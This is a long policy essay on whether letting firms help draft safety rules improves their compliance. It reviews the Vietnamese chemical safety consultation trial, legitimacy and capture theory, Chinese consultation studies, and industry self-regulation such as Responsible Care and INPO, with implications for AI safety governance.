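# Industry Participation as a Compliance Tool in AI Safety Governance: China and the West Compared

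## What firm participation is meant to achieve and how its effects can be told apart

Industry participation in rule-making means any formal role that regulated firms have in making a rule, from commenting in writing on a draft to sitting on the committee that writes it. Regulators in older industries such as chemicals and aviation have long relied on it. Governments in China, the European Union and the United States now let artificial intelligence (AI) companies help write AI safety rules. Officials need the companies' knowledge because the developers of a large AI model usually understand it better than regulators do. Many officials and scholars also hope that firms will be more willing to obey rules they helped make. Participation would then serve as a compliance tool, alongside inspections and fines.

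An engineer from an AI company might sit on a committee that is writing a safety test for AI models, propose wording and argue about the pass mark. If the company's own model has to take the test a year later and passes, an outsider who knows only the result cannot tell why. The engineer may have persuaded colleagues that the test measures a real danger, so that they now design models with that danger in mind. The engineer may also have learned early what the test would contain, or talked the committee into a test that the model could already pass, or the company may have come to trust the committee.

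### Forms of participation

The weakest form of participation is notice and comment, in which a regulator publishes a draft rule and invites written comments before finalising it. The regulator still writes the rule and may ignore the comments. In a closed-door consultation, officials choose which firms to meet, and the two sides can bargain without a public record. A drafting seat goes further, because the firm's staff write part of the text. For example, Chinese AI safety standards include companies among the "drafting units" listed as authors.

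In the most extensive form of participation, the firm writes the rules itself. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed a version they called enforced self-regulation. The state requires each firm to write its own rules, and a public authority approves them. If the firm fails to enforce them, the state does.

This ordering by influence is rough. A well-connected firm in a private meeting may have more influence than a junior member of a large committee. The more influential forms of participation also tend to include fewer firms, since thousands can comment on a draft but only a few can help write it. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, contrast the back-room access of large, connected firms with an open invitation to a representative range of firms. Evidence about one of these arrangements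 does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Three routes from participation to compliance

Malesky and Taussig distinguish three ways that participation could raise firms' compliance. The simplest is by informing them. A firm that sees a draft learns what the rule will require, and may also conclude that the government means to enforce it. For this purpose, mailing every firm a clear summary might work as well as asking for its opinion.

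On the legitimacy route, participation raises perceived legitimacy, which here means a firm's belief that the regulator is competent and entitled to make the rule. A manager who thinks officials understand the business may accept a costly requirement instead of evading it.

In the substantive change route, participation works by changing the text of the rule. Firms can supply information that regulators lack about costs, quality and daily practice, so participation may produce a better rule, but it may also produce a weaker one. Earlier research on notice and comment, cited by Malesky and Taussig, found that comments can lead to self-interested changes and that businesses drive such changes more often than other commenters do.

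Changes that improve a rule and changes that weaken it can look alike from outside. Suppose a draft test requires a model to refuse 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and the company's model refuses 91. The engineer shows that six of the nine requests the model answered were harmless chemistry homework. The committee could replace those six with dangerous requests, which the model refuses, raising its score to 97. Or it could keep the faulty requests and lower the pass mark to 90. The same model passes either way, so only someone who reads the requests can tell whether the public lost protection.

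The substantive change route is also hard to detect with the most obvious method, comparing firms that took part with firms that did not. A revised rule binds both groups, and both may adjust to it in the same way. Malesky and Taussig point out that the comparison would then show no effect, even if the revision had greatly changed compliance everywhere. To detect this route, a researcher has to compare the drafts and trace each change to the firm that asked for it.

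### Why "internalization or legitimation" is not a clean choice

Debates about consultation often include two interpretations of what it does. In the first, internalization, a firm follows a norm because it accepts it, so it keeps complying when checks are absent or costs rise. In the second, legitimation, participation makes a rule or regulator look acceptable while firms carry on as before. The two are hard to tell apart because making a rule or regulator look acceptable can itself change what firms do.

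The psychologist Tom Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to believe it is appropriate, proper and just, and so to defer to its decisions out of obligation. According to the theory of procedural justice, much of this belief comes from how the authority makes decisions and treats people. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, list the elements of procedural justice as voice and neutrality in making decisions, and trust and respect in treating people. They contrast this with rule by sanctions, whose effect fades when the authority is no longer watching. Sanctions can also crowd out people's existing motives to comply, so that surveillance creates a need for more surveillance.

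If Tyler is right, a firm's higher opinion of the regulator is not evidence that participation was cosmetic. In Malesky and Taussig's experiment in Vietnam, firms invited to comment on a draft thought better of regulators and complied somewhat more. But obeying out of respect for the regulator is different from accepting the norm. A company that runs a safety test because it trusts the agency, rather than because it believes in the test, may stop when a new government replaces the agency's leadership.

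In a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought a procedure was, while actually speaking did not. A regulator might therefore earn goodwill by inviting comments even if it uses few of them, at least until firms notice.

Researchers still disagree about how far fair treatment causes compliance, even among individuals. Nagin and Telep had questioned whether research plausibly showed that fair treatment by police makes citizens more law-abiding. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they reached a similar conclusion about crime, but found encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes and that some forms of community policing improve citizens' views of the police. By contrast, a thesis by Posch, which draws on a randomised trial in Scotland and several online experiments,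 finds causal support for the central role of procedural justice. These findings concern people's dealings with the police and may not apply to companies, which have lawyers, shareholders and competitors to consider. Managers may respect a regulator but still face budget pressure not to comply.

### What acceptance would mean

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman defined "internalization" more exactly by distinguishing it from compliance and identification. He published the distinction in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) and revisited it in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). Compliance, in his narrow sense, means accepting influence to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. Identification rests on a relationship in which a person wants to meet the expectations of a role or be like someone else. A person internalizes a demand when it fits their own values.

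Kelman came to the problem through a study of schoolchildren. They heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their views, then wrote essays giving their opinions. Some had strong instructions to side with the speaker and an assured reward for doing so, while others had much more freedom. The children under pressure agreed with the speaker more in their essays, but questionnaires given before and after the talk showed that the freer group changed their minds more.

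His later experiment separated the three processes. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker appeared to have power over rewards, one was attractive, one was credible, and the fourth, included for comparison, was none of these. The students then gave their opinions under one of three conditions, in which the speaker could observe their answers, was only prominent in their minds, or was neither observing nor prominent. The powerful speaker influenced the students' opinions only when able to observe their answers. The attractive speaker's influence lasted as long as the students had the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker's influence appeared even when the speaker was neither observing nor prominent.

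Identification is easy to overlook in the AI case. An engineer on the drafting committee may follow the test to keep the other members' respect, and may lose interest after changing jobs. Kelman studied individuals. Malesky and Taussig deliberately extend the psychology of legitimacy from people to firms, but a firm has no attitudes apart from those of its staff and owners, so evidence of internalization by a firm has to come mainly from its pattern of conduct.

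### When high compliance means little

A good compliance record can also come from a rule that requires the wrong thing. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "regulation is acquired by the industry" generally, and works mainly for the industry's benefit. This idea is now called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in that paper. In its general sense, capture means that firms influence a rule or a regulator to serve their own interests.

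Stigler's main illustration was the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. He expected limits to be looser where farms had many trucks, where highways were good and where railways mostly carried long-distance freight, which trucks threatened least. The state data matched these predictions. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of freight if it served only one railway station, but half that if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

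As the trucks show, a captured rule can be strict. Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of rivals. A large AI developer might therefore welcome an expensive safety test that a start-up could not afford. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the theory to technology law and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson is arguing against new technology-specific statutes, and bases the prediction on theory and on other industries. Stigler's claim was probably too broad. He conceded exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and an essay in ProMarket fifty years later defended the article's contribution but said that he "overclaims". Company participation does not prove capture, so each text has to be checked for it.

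Firms can also leave demanding rules intact but change little in practice. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, describes this symbolic compliance in American civil rights law. Virtually every company has an antidiscrimination policy, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior posts. Edelman partly blames broad and ambiguous law, which leaves managers to decide what it means from day to day. Courts then treat the policies and training programmes as signs of fair practice without examining whether they work. The managers' interpretation thus becomes part of the law, although they had no formal role in drafting it. The same question of whether policies change what firms do applies to AI developers' safety frameworks, the published documents in which they state which severe risks they test for and what they will do if they find them.

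Ayres and Braithwaite accept that close cooperation leads to capture and propose ways to prevent it. Their regulator starts with persuasion, moves up an "enforcement pyramid" of harsher measures if a firm does not respond, and moves back down when the firm improves. The harsher the measures at the top, the less often the agency should need them. They also want citizens' groups to take part as a third party, which they call tripartism. Braithwaite has since said bluntly that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. For AI rules, it therefore matters who else sat on the engineer's committee.

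### Five tests of internalization

Kelman's experiments suggest that one sign of acceptance is how a company behaves when nobody is observing. A company that accepts a safety test will run it even on a model that only its own staff use and that no regulator will ever ask about. Outsiders seldom see this behavior, so the evidence usually has to come from employees, later investigations or auditors with real access.

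The next test is whether a firm still complies when doing so would hurt its business, for instance when a competitor is about to release a product and a failed safety test would mean months of delay. Compliance that requires little sacrifice reveals little about motive. A single lapse is also weak evidence, since Kelman cautions that competing values can override even internalized behaviour.

Doing more than a rule requires is another sign that a developer has accepted the rule's purpose. Kelman found that attitudes rooted in people's values were more flexible and spread more readily to other issues. Similarly, a developer that accepts the purpose of a test will probably look for related dangers that the test omits. But a developer that does this may instead be seeking publicity or trying to set a standard that competitors will struggle to meet.

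Researchers can tell whether firms accept a practice or only fear punishment by checking whether they drop it once the pressure ends, such as when a legislature repeals a rule or an agency loses staff. Habit may make the result harder to interpret, since a company that has already hired a testing team can keep it going at little extra cost.

The remaining test is whether participants behave differently from comparable non-participants. It is the only one of the five that links good conduct to participation, because a firm could pass the other four if its founders already cared about safety before any official consulted them.

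The competing explanations for the engineer's result should leave different traces:

| Explanation | Safety practice | After checks stop | Participants against comparable non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Improves where the firm had not known the rule | Depends on the firm's other motives | Differ only if non-participants lacked the information |
| Perceived legitimacy | Improves | Holds while the firm respects the regulator | Differ |
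| Better rule | May improve at every firm | Depends on the firm's other motives | Little or no difference |
| Weaker rule | Need not change | Little to abandon | Little or no difference |
| Symbolic compliance | Stays the same behind new documents | Documents may survive | May differ on paper only |
| Internalization | Improves | Tends to hold | Differ, if participation caused it |

### The selection problem

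Participants and non-participants are hard to compare fairly because firms usually choose whether to take part. Careful firms may volunteer because they already do most of what the rule will require. Their excellent later record will then seem to result from participation, even though it comes from their earlier habits.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, examined when promises to self-regulate led to better compliance among American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on firms' better motives but cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties. They studied commitments to self-regulate rather than membership of drafting committees, but their finding is a reason not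 to expect participation to have the same effect on careful and careless firms.

Selection can also bias the comparison in the other direction. On Stigler's reasoning, the firms most eager to participate are those with the most to gain from shaping the rule in their favor. Officials also select firms when they invite companies that they know or that have staff to spare. A researcher who does not know which kind of selection dominated cannot tell whether the raw comparison overstates or understates the effect of participation.

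Inviting firms at random removes the problem, because the invited and uninvited groups should be alike on average beforehand. Malesky and Taussig did this, and gave one group information about the draft without asking for comments, which separates the effect of learning the rule from the effect of having a say in it. AI regulators have few frontier firms to work with, and leaving some of the largest out of a consultation by lottery would be awkward. Researchers can still compare a company's conduct before and after it took part, or check whether it follows the clauses it argued for more faithfully than those it opposed. These comparisons are weaker, since a scandal or a new competitor could change the company's conduct at the same time.

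### How the political system could matter

The political system may affect what participation does, first through the threat of enforcement behind the rules. Braithwaite holds that firms cooperate on problems earlier when they can see that the regulator is able to escalate, while Tyler and Mentovich warn that threats make firms less willing to obey voluntarily. Both could be true of the same regulator, depending on whether firms experience the threat as a last resort or as the reason for every meeting.

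If a company can safely decline an invitation, criticise a draft or challenge a rule in court, its agreement is some evidence of what it thinks. Agreement is harder to interpret under consultative authoritarianism, in which a single ruling party regularly asks citizens and firms for their views without giving them power over the decision. Research that Malesky and Taussig cite finds that such consultation helps authoritarian governments last, so a government might value it even if compliance never improved. Kelman found with schoolchildren that pressure can increase outward agreement while changing fewer minds.

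The political system also affects what outsiders can learn. In Vietnam, Malesky and Taussig avoided any question that might seem to challenge Communist Party rule, because managers would have given the safe answer. They asked instead whether officials understood "business like this one" well enough to regulate it, and treated the behaviour they observed as more reliable than the replies. A free press and independent courts make it easier to check what a company says about itself, though a company in a democracy can also keep its internal test results secret.

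## The Vietnamese chemical safety experiment

In September 2014 Vietnam's labour ministry drafted a rule to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. Malesky and Taussig used the draft in a randomised trial, published in 2019, to test whether asking firms for comments makes them more likely to comply. They worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association partly funded by the state and led by Communist Party members. The chamber consulted a randomly selected group of firms.

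Since 2008, Vietnamese law has required ministries to post draft rules for at least 60 days of public comment. Many ministries ignored this requirement, and they posted only 39% of the documents they issued, according to the chamber's figures. Company owners had little faith in the resulting rules. Rutgers Business School's *Will going digital impact the potential of 'notice-and-comment' in developing countries* describes annual surveys in which half of private owners have consistently agreed that the main goal of regulation is to help local officials collect bribes.

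### How the trial worked

The researchers began with a tax-office list of 18,701 firms in Hanoi and ten nearby provinces, all in industries that use dangerous chemicals. Phone calls showed that more than 11,000 were no longer active and that many others did not use dangerous chemicals. Of the 2,635 firms that did, 1,200 agreed to take part. Between October 2014 and January 2015, a team surveyed each one in person, meeting the chief executive in 64% of cases.

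A placebo group of 388 firms watched a short video about the chamber's work on draft rules in general. The chamber mailed an information-only group of 295 firms the draft and a summary of the 11 clauses most likely to take up their time or money, and they watched a video explaining those clauses. The remaining 517 firms, the consulted group, got the same material and then answered questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it. They later received a report on how the drafting committee had revised the text, with replies to some of the comments.

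About 13 months after the first visits, the chamber offered every firm a free audit by a chemical safety specialist, who would advise on the cheapest way to comply. The auditors did not know the study's design or hypotheses. They interviewed a manager and then asked to see the factory floor, where they scored the firm from one to five on each clause that applied to its business. A score of three or more counted as compliance. By then the ministry had dropped one of the 11 clauses, leaving 10 to check.

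| | Placebo | Information only | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms at first visit | 388 | 295 | 517 |
| Firms at second visit | 265 | 205 | 360 |
| Had heard of the draft | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| Admitted the auditor | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Average compliance, counting refusals as zero | 36% | 35% | 40% |

### What changed among the consulted firms

At both visits, the team asked managers whether officials understood their business well enough to regulate it. Agreement rose from 50% to 73% among consulted firms, a gain of 24 percentage points, and from 52% to 69% in the other two groups together, a gain of 17 points. Most of the improvement therefore occurred without consultation. Malesky and Taussig attribute it to the unusually positive picture of rule-making that every firm received, which included the offer of free advice. The consulted firms had started slightly lower, so they finished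 only four points ahead.

Consulted firms were also more willing to let the auditor into their factories. Malesky and Taussig describe them as 8 to 10% more likely to do so than firms that had only received information, though in their statistical model these figures are percentage points. Compared with the placebo group, the gain was 6 to 8 points. Managers made this choice face to face with someone who could recognise a violation. Malesky and Taussig consider admission their most reliable test, although they had not listed it as an outcome in the analysis plan they registered before the trial.

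The headline compliance rates are 42% among consulted firms and 36% in the control group, counting every refusal as complete non-compliance. Malesky and Taussig call this an improvement of "nearly 15%", a relative figure based on an unrounded estimate of 5.5 percentage points over a base of about 36%. Dividing the rounded rates gives 17% instead. J-PAL, the research network that helped fund the work, reports the same 5.5-point difference as 40.9% against 35.4% in its summary, *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*.

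The 5.5-point gain is again relative to firms that had only received information. The adjusted gain over placebo firms was 3.8 points. It fell to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance, once the model accounted for differences in how strict or persuasive auditors were. Consultation may have made factories safer, but the effect was small, and most consulted firms still broke most of the rule by this measure.

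### How much depends on the firms that refused

The compliance result depends heavily on the 38% of firms that kept the auditor out. Nobody knows what those factories looked like. Among firms that let the auditor in, average compliance was 61%. If that figure was the same in every group, the gap between consulted and placebo firms follows from a simple product:

gap = (difference in admission rates) × (compliance of admitting firms − compliance of refusing firms)

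Of the consulted firms, 66% admitted auditors, compared with 60% of the others. If refusing firms complied with nothing, this six-point difference alone would produce a compliance gap of 0.06 × 61, or 3.7 points, even if the consulted firms' factories were no safer than the others that auditors saw. That is almost the whole difference in the raw averages. The table shows how the gap changes with the assumption about refusing firms.

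| Assumed compliance of refusing firms | Consulted average | Placebo average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.3% | 36.6% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 50.5% | 48.6% | 1.9 |
| 61% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 67.5% | 68.6% | −1.1 |

Malesky and Taussig ran a fuller version of this check, adjusting for firms' size and industry and comparing consulted firms with those that had only received information. They gave the refusing firms random compliance scores and raised the average step by step. The effect stayed statistically significant until refusing firms averaged 32% compliance, and stayed positive until they averaged 60%. They therefore say their finding holds on the condition that refusing firms were no more than half as likely to comply as firms that admitted the auditor. Another standard method, which allows for consulted firms' greater willingness to be audited, placed the true effect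 between a decrease of 5.9 points and an increase of 7.8.

It is plausible but unproven that the firms that refused audits were less safe. A firm with blocked exits and leaking drums has an obvious reason to turn an auditor away. But a manager who fears being asked for a bribe might refuse even if the factory is safe, and firms that refused were more likely to say that officials use regulations to extract bribes (50% versus 43%). Two auditors in Hanoi also had much more trouble getting in than their colleagues, which suggests that some refusals had more to do with the auditor than with the factory. Dropping those two auditors from the analysis changed the results little.

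Malesky and Taussig also separately analyzed districts where auditors got into more than 80% of factories, to reduce the effect of refusals. Consulted firms there complied about six points more than informed firms. A comparison of closely matched audited firms showed a gain of about five points. These differences may reflect a real improvement on the factory floor, but they come from samples of 207 and 162 firms, and neither is statistically significant.

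### What the comments did to the rule

Only 28% of consulted firms made comments that the researchers' chemical safety experts judged substantial enough to help the drafting committee. The others answered the multiple-choice questions or offered remarks too vague to act on. When Malesky and Taussig removed the commenters, along with similar firms from the other groups, the estimated effects on access and compliance grew. Winning concessions for themselves therefore cannot be the only reason firms complied. Firms that made substantial comments were less likely to admit the auditor than other consulted firms, perhaps because the managers with specific objections were those who knew their firms were in breach. But the effect on managers' opinion of officials shrank by almost a third without the commenters and became statistically weaker.

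The comments could still have helped every firm by improving the rule, and the ministry needed the help. *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers* (Malesky and Taussig, 2019) reports that the ministry's labour safety bureau had seven full-time employees and three interns, and that the drafting committee had no chemist. The committee had visited a large state-owned company and copied most of its internal safety standards into the draft. That company used only chemicals whose fires water can put out, so the draft required firms to use only water-based extinguishers. Other firms used chemicals whose fires water can't put out, and would have broken the law by keeping the right extinguisher. The committee corrected the mistake after several firms pointed it out.

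Other revisions reduced protection. The draft banned welding within 20 metres of a chemical store, and one consulted firm asked for a shorter distance where a wall stood between the welding and the store. The committee cut the distance to 15 metres for everyone, with or without a wall.

How far firms changed the text is uncertain, because the two papers give different counts. In the trial paper, Malesky and Taussig trace only three changes directly to firms' comments. These concerned washing taps, shields against flames and the meaning of "operator position". In the follow-up, they credit business participation with changing eight of the 11 clauses. Cases like the welding clause, where a firm raised the issue but did not get the change it wanted, may explain part of the difference. The follow-up rates two of the eight revisions as safer than the original, three as neutral and three as less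 safe.

The follow-up tested how other businesses saw the revisions by showing old and new versions of the clauses to 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City, far from the original trial. Managers were 21% more likely to favour a change if it had come from firms like theirs, even when nobody had told them where it came from. This preference appeared mainly among managers prompted to think about worker safety and was not significant among those prompted to think about business success. Other firms apparently valued the revisions for improving protection rather than for saving money, though the safety ratings only partly support that view. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show whether the revisions raised compliance.

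### Which explanation survives

Information has the least support of the three routes from participation to compliance. Firms that received the draft without a request for comments were more than twice as likely as placebo firms to have heard of it, yet they were no more likely to admit auditors or to comply. Consulted firms learned more about the draft than informed firms, so Malesky and Taussig checked whether the extra information explained the difference in outcomes. They sent the report on the committee's revisions to 97 randomly chosen firms in the information group, and it had no visible effect. Answering questions about each clause may still teach managers more than watching a video, or lead them to expect inspections. Malesky and Taussig leave both possibilities to future research.

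Changes to the rule remain untested as a route to compliance, because the same final text applied to all three groups.

Perceived legitimacy is the best remaining explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes mainly from one question about whether officials are competent, and a manager can think officials are competent without accepting their right to impose a cost. Malesky and Taussig acknowledge that a single self-reported measure is weak. They also did not show that the firms whose opinion of officials improved were the ones that later complied. A firm's answer at the first visit did not predict whether it would later admit the auditor or follow the rule.

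Another problem for the legitimacy explanation is that, at the second visit, 42% of consulted firms said they had never heard of the draft on which the chamber had asked their views. They may have kept a good impression of the meeting but forgotten its subject. If so, some may have let the chamber in to return the courtesy of being asked for their opinion.

The trial offers little evidence that firms internalised the rule. Auditors also checked four safety requirements that the first visit had not covered, two from the same regulation and two from a separate fire safety rule, and consulted firms did no better on these. A manager who had come to care more about chemical safety would probably have improved the alarms and extinguishers as well as the washing taps, so the result suggests that firms were cooperating with a particular request.

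### How far the result travels

About 30% of the firms dropped out before the second visit, most of them by refusing to take part again. Dropout rates were almost equal across the groups, so dropout probably did not create the differences between them. But it does narrow the population to which the results apply. Fewer than half of the eligible firms had joined in the first place, and those that stayed were willing to deal with a state-linked chamber twice.

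The audits were also gentler than real inspections. The auditors offered free advice, promised not to pass on what they saw, and could not impose fines. Fear of an immediate penalty therefore played little part, which makes the audits useful for studying voluntary cooperation, but they do not show how the same firms would treat an inspector who could close the factory. The auditors also had to rely on their own judgment, because the rule was so badly written that even well-meaning firms needed help to interpret it.

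The largest obstacle to applying the result to AI is that most of the firms were small. Fewer than a fifth had more than 50 employees. Consultation raised access by about 12 points and compliance by 8 among firms with 10 to 200 employees, but its estimated effect on compliance was negative among larger firms. That negative estimate comes from few firms and its size is hard to believe, but there was no sign of a gain. Large firms in the control group already complied far more than small ones, which Malesky and Taussig attribute to their visibility to inspectors.

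The owners of small Vietnamese manufacturers also had a personal stake in this rule, because they often work on site and would be hurt in a fire or explosion. Malesky and Taussig caution that consultation might do less where the harm falls on outsiders, as with pollution or unsafe food. Many of the dangers that AI safety rules address would also fall mostly on outsiders. For example, a developer that releases a model that can help with a cyberattack is unlikely to be the victim.

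### When firms think nobody listened

All the consulted firms in the trial received a report on the revisions, which gave them some reason to think that the government had listened. An earlier study, *The Danger of Not Listening to Firms* (Malesky and Taussig, 2017), also found that participation made Vietnamese firms more likely to comply, but only if they saw the government as responsive to their input. Firms that took part and found it unresponsive were less likely to comply than if they had never taken part.

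This finding should be treated with caution, because a firm already on bad terms with officials may both feel ignored and break more rules. Malesky and Taussig had hoped to test responsiveness by random assignment in the later trial, but too few firms made usable comments. Still, the earlier result casts doubt on whether a regulator can keep gaining goodwill from consultations that change nothing. Firms in the trial dealt with one draft over little more than a year, whereas an AI company that comments on several drafts a year will learn much sooner whether regulators read its comments.

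### Evidence from China

The closest Chinese evidence compares provinces rather than firms. *Participation and Compliance*, a chapter of *China's Governance Puzzle* (Stromseth, Malesky and colleagues, 2017), uses records of public consultation collected from government websites, almanacs and archives to compare provinces with one another and over time. More consultation was associated with fewer labour disputes. The chapter found little support for the idea that consultation improves the implementation of environmental policy. The exception was wastewater management, which was better in provinces that combined more consultation with denser networks of civil society groups. The book's opening chapter, *China's Approach to Governance Reform*, states the environmental result more strongly and includes fewer environmental violations among the effects of consultation. The detailed chapter's more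 cautious wording is safer to rely on.

These are correlations, and the provinces chose when to consult. Stromseth and colleagues found that provinces tended to consult when policy was volatile, so some disputes might have fallen anyway. Disputes can also fall because workers complain less rather than because employers obey the law more. The consultations were open to the public, so they are limited evidence of what happens when a regulator consults the companies it regulates. The wastewater result does fit Ayres and Braithwaite's argument for bringing in citizens' groups as a third party.

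Rory Truex's survey experiment, *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), gives stronger causal evidence, but only about attitudes. Truex showed a random selection of Chinese internet users the new online portals for taking part in the work of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Those who saw the portals were more satisfied with the regime and felt it was more responsive. The effect was limited to less educated people who were shut out of politics.

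In the Vietnamese trial, the gains were also among smaller firms that rarely had any say in policy. A leading AI company that already meets officials regularly is more like the educated citizens and the large factories, and neither study found a benefit for those groups.

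## Chemicals, nuclear power, aviation and online platforms before AI

Large companies helped write or apply safety rules long before AI regulators invited them to. Chemical manufacturers wrote their own environmental code, and nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another. Boeing engineers certified parts of the company's aircraft on behalf of the American government, and internet platforms drafted the European Union's first code on disinformation. These firms are much larger than the Vietnamese factories and have longer records. But they were not randomly assigned to take part, so the evidence about cause and effect is weaker than in the Vietnamese trial.

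### Negotiated rules in the United States

American agencies have also given firms a formal role in drafting government rules. In negotiated rule-making, an agency brings together the groups that a rule will affect, such as companies, environmental organisations and state officials, and asks them to agree on a draft. The agency then publishes the draft for comment as usual. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits, because the people most likely to sue would already have accepted the text.

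The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested both expectations in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). Negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took about three years on average, roughly as long as its other significant rules. Opponents challenged six of the 12 finished negotiated rules in court, a higher share than for comparable rules the EPA wrote alone. Agencies are supposed to choose negotiation when agreement looks likely, which should have favoured the negotiated rules. Coglianese suggests that negotiation creates disputes of its own, for example over who takes part in the talks and whether the agency has kept to the agreement.

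In *Assessing the Assessors* (2000), Philip Harter, a lawyer who had long promoted the procedure, argued that Coglianese had mismeasured how long some rules took and had given too much weight to minor lawsuits. But even by Harter's account, some negotiated rules were still challenged in court.

Participants liked negotiated rulemaking more than the court records would suggest. Langbein and Kerwin (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making*, interviewed people who had worked on eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rules. Those who had worked on negotiated rules were more satisfied with the process and the final rule. This fits the Vietnamese finding that consultation improves firms' opinion of regulators. None of these studies measured whether factories complied better with the rules their representatives had negotiated.

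### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Jennifer Nash, who studies trade association codes like this one, observes that associations have imposed them only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider unsafe.

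The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt the programme. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

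*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical firms. It used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories must report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

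Simply adding up pounds of emissions would have treated food colouring and nerve-damaging chemicals alike. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each facility with others of its kind:

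relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size and industry sector

A positive score meant a facility polluted more than its size and products would predict. King and Lenox averaged the scores across each firm's facilities and measured how much the average fell from one year to the next.

Firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in their sectors and tended to work in dirtier sectors. After joining, they showed no sign of improving faster than non-members. The table gives the estimated difference between members' and non-members' yearly improvement from 1990 to 1996. A negative number means members improved more slowly.

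| Comparison | Difference | Distinguishable from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Between firms | −0.045 | Yes |
| Between facilities | −0.021 | Yes |
| Within the same firm over time | −0.070 | No |
| Within the same facility over time | −0.009 | No |

The effect is small. Yearly changes in firms' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4, nearly nine times the first estimate. The two comparisons over time remove any fixed difference between members and non-members, but they rely only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made firms worse, and more confident that it did not make them better.

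King and Lenox also found that non-members' total emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after the programme began in 1989 than before, while members' fell only about two points faster. They suggest the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry dropped by nearly half during the study, so a member could truthfully have advertised large reductions that had little to do with membership.

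They argue that membership worked as a kind of insurance. As long as outsiders could not tell careful companies from polluting ones, a polluter could point to the programme after an accident to appear careful. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the general problem that poor performers have a reason to join and then let others do the work.

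Members may instead have reported their emissions more accurately and so looked dirtier, or they may already have made the cheapest cuts. The study also covers only emissions, and Responsible Care may have done more for accident planning or the safety of deliveries. But its result agrees with an earlier policy assessment from Australia, in which Cunningham (1994, *Policing Pollution*) identified similar weaknesses and recommended a three-sided approach in place of self-regulation alone.

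The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. It still collects performance figures from the companies themselves and warns that it "cannot, and does not, independently verify" the figures.

### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Short and Toffel studied facilities that promised to regulate themselves when they joined an EPA scheme, which offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Firms with poor records tended to break their promises. Facilities were more likely to follow through when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had joined under an explicit threat of punishment.

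These two findings are compatible because inspection and threats affect firms at different times. Regular inspection makes it risky for a firm to abandon a promise and reassures careful firms that their competitors are not cheating. A threat just before signing brings in firms that only want the threat to go away. Responsible Care neither closely inspected members' compliance with its codes nor chose its members carefully.

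### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many borrowed from other plants, to each site for about two weeks. The teams watch and interview workers and grade the plant from one to five. INPO keeps the grades from the public but discusses them at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

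*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the standard account of why this worked. After Three Mile Island, another serious accident anywhere could have ended public tolerance of every reactor in the country, so well-run companies had reason to worry about badly run ones. Federal law also ties the companies together financially by requiring reactor owners to contribute to the compensation if damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Jack Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the government regulator, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

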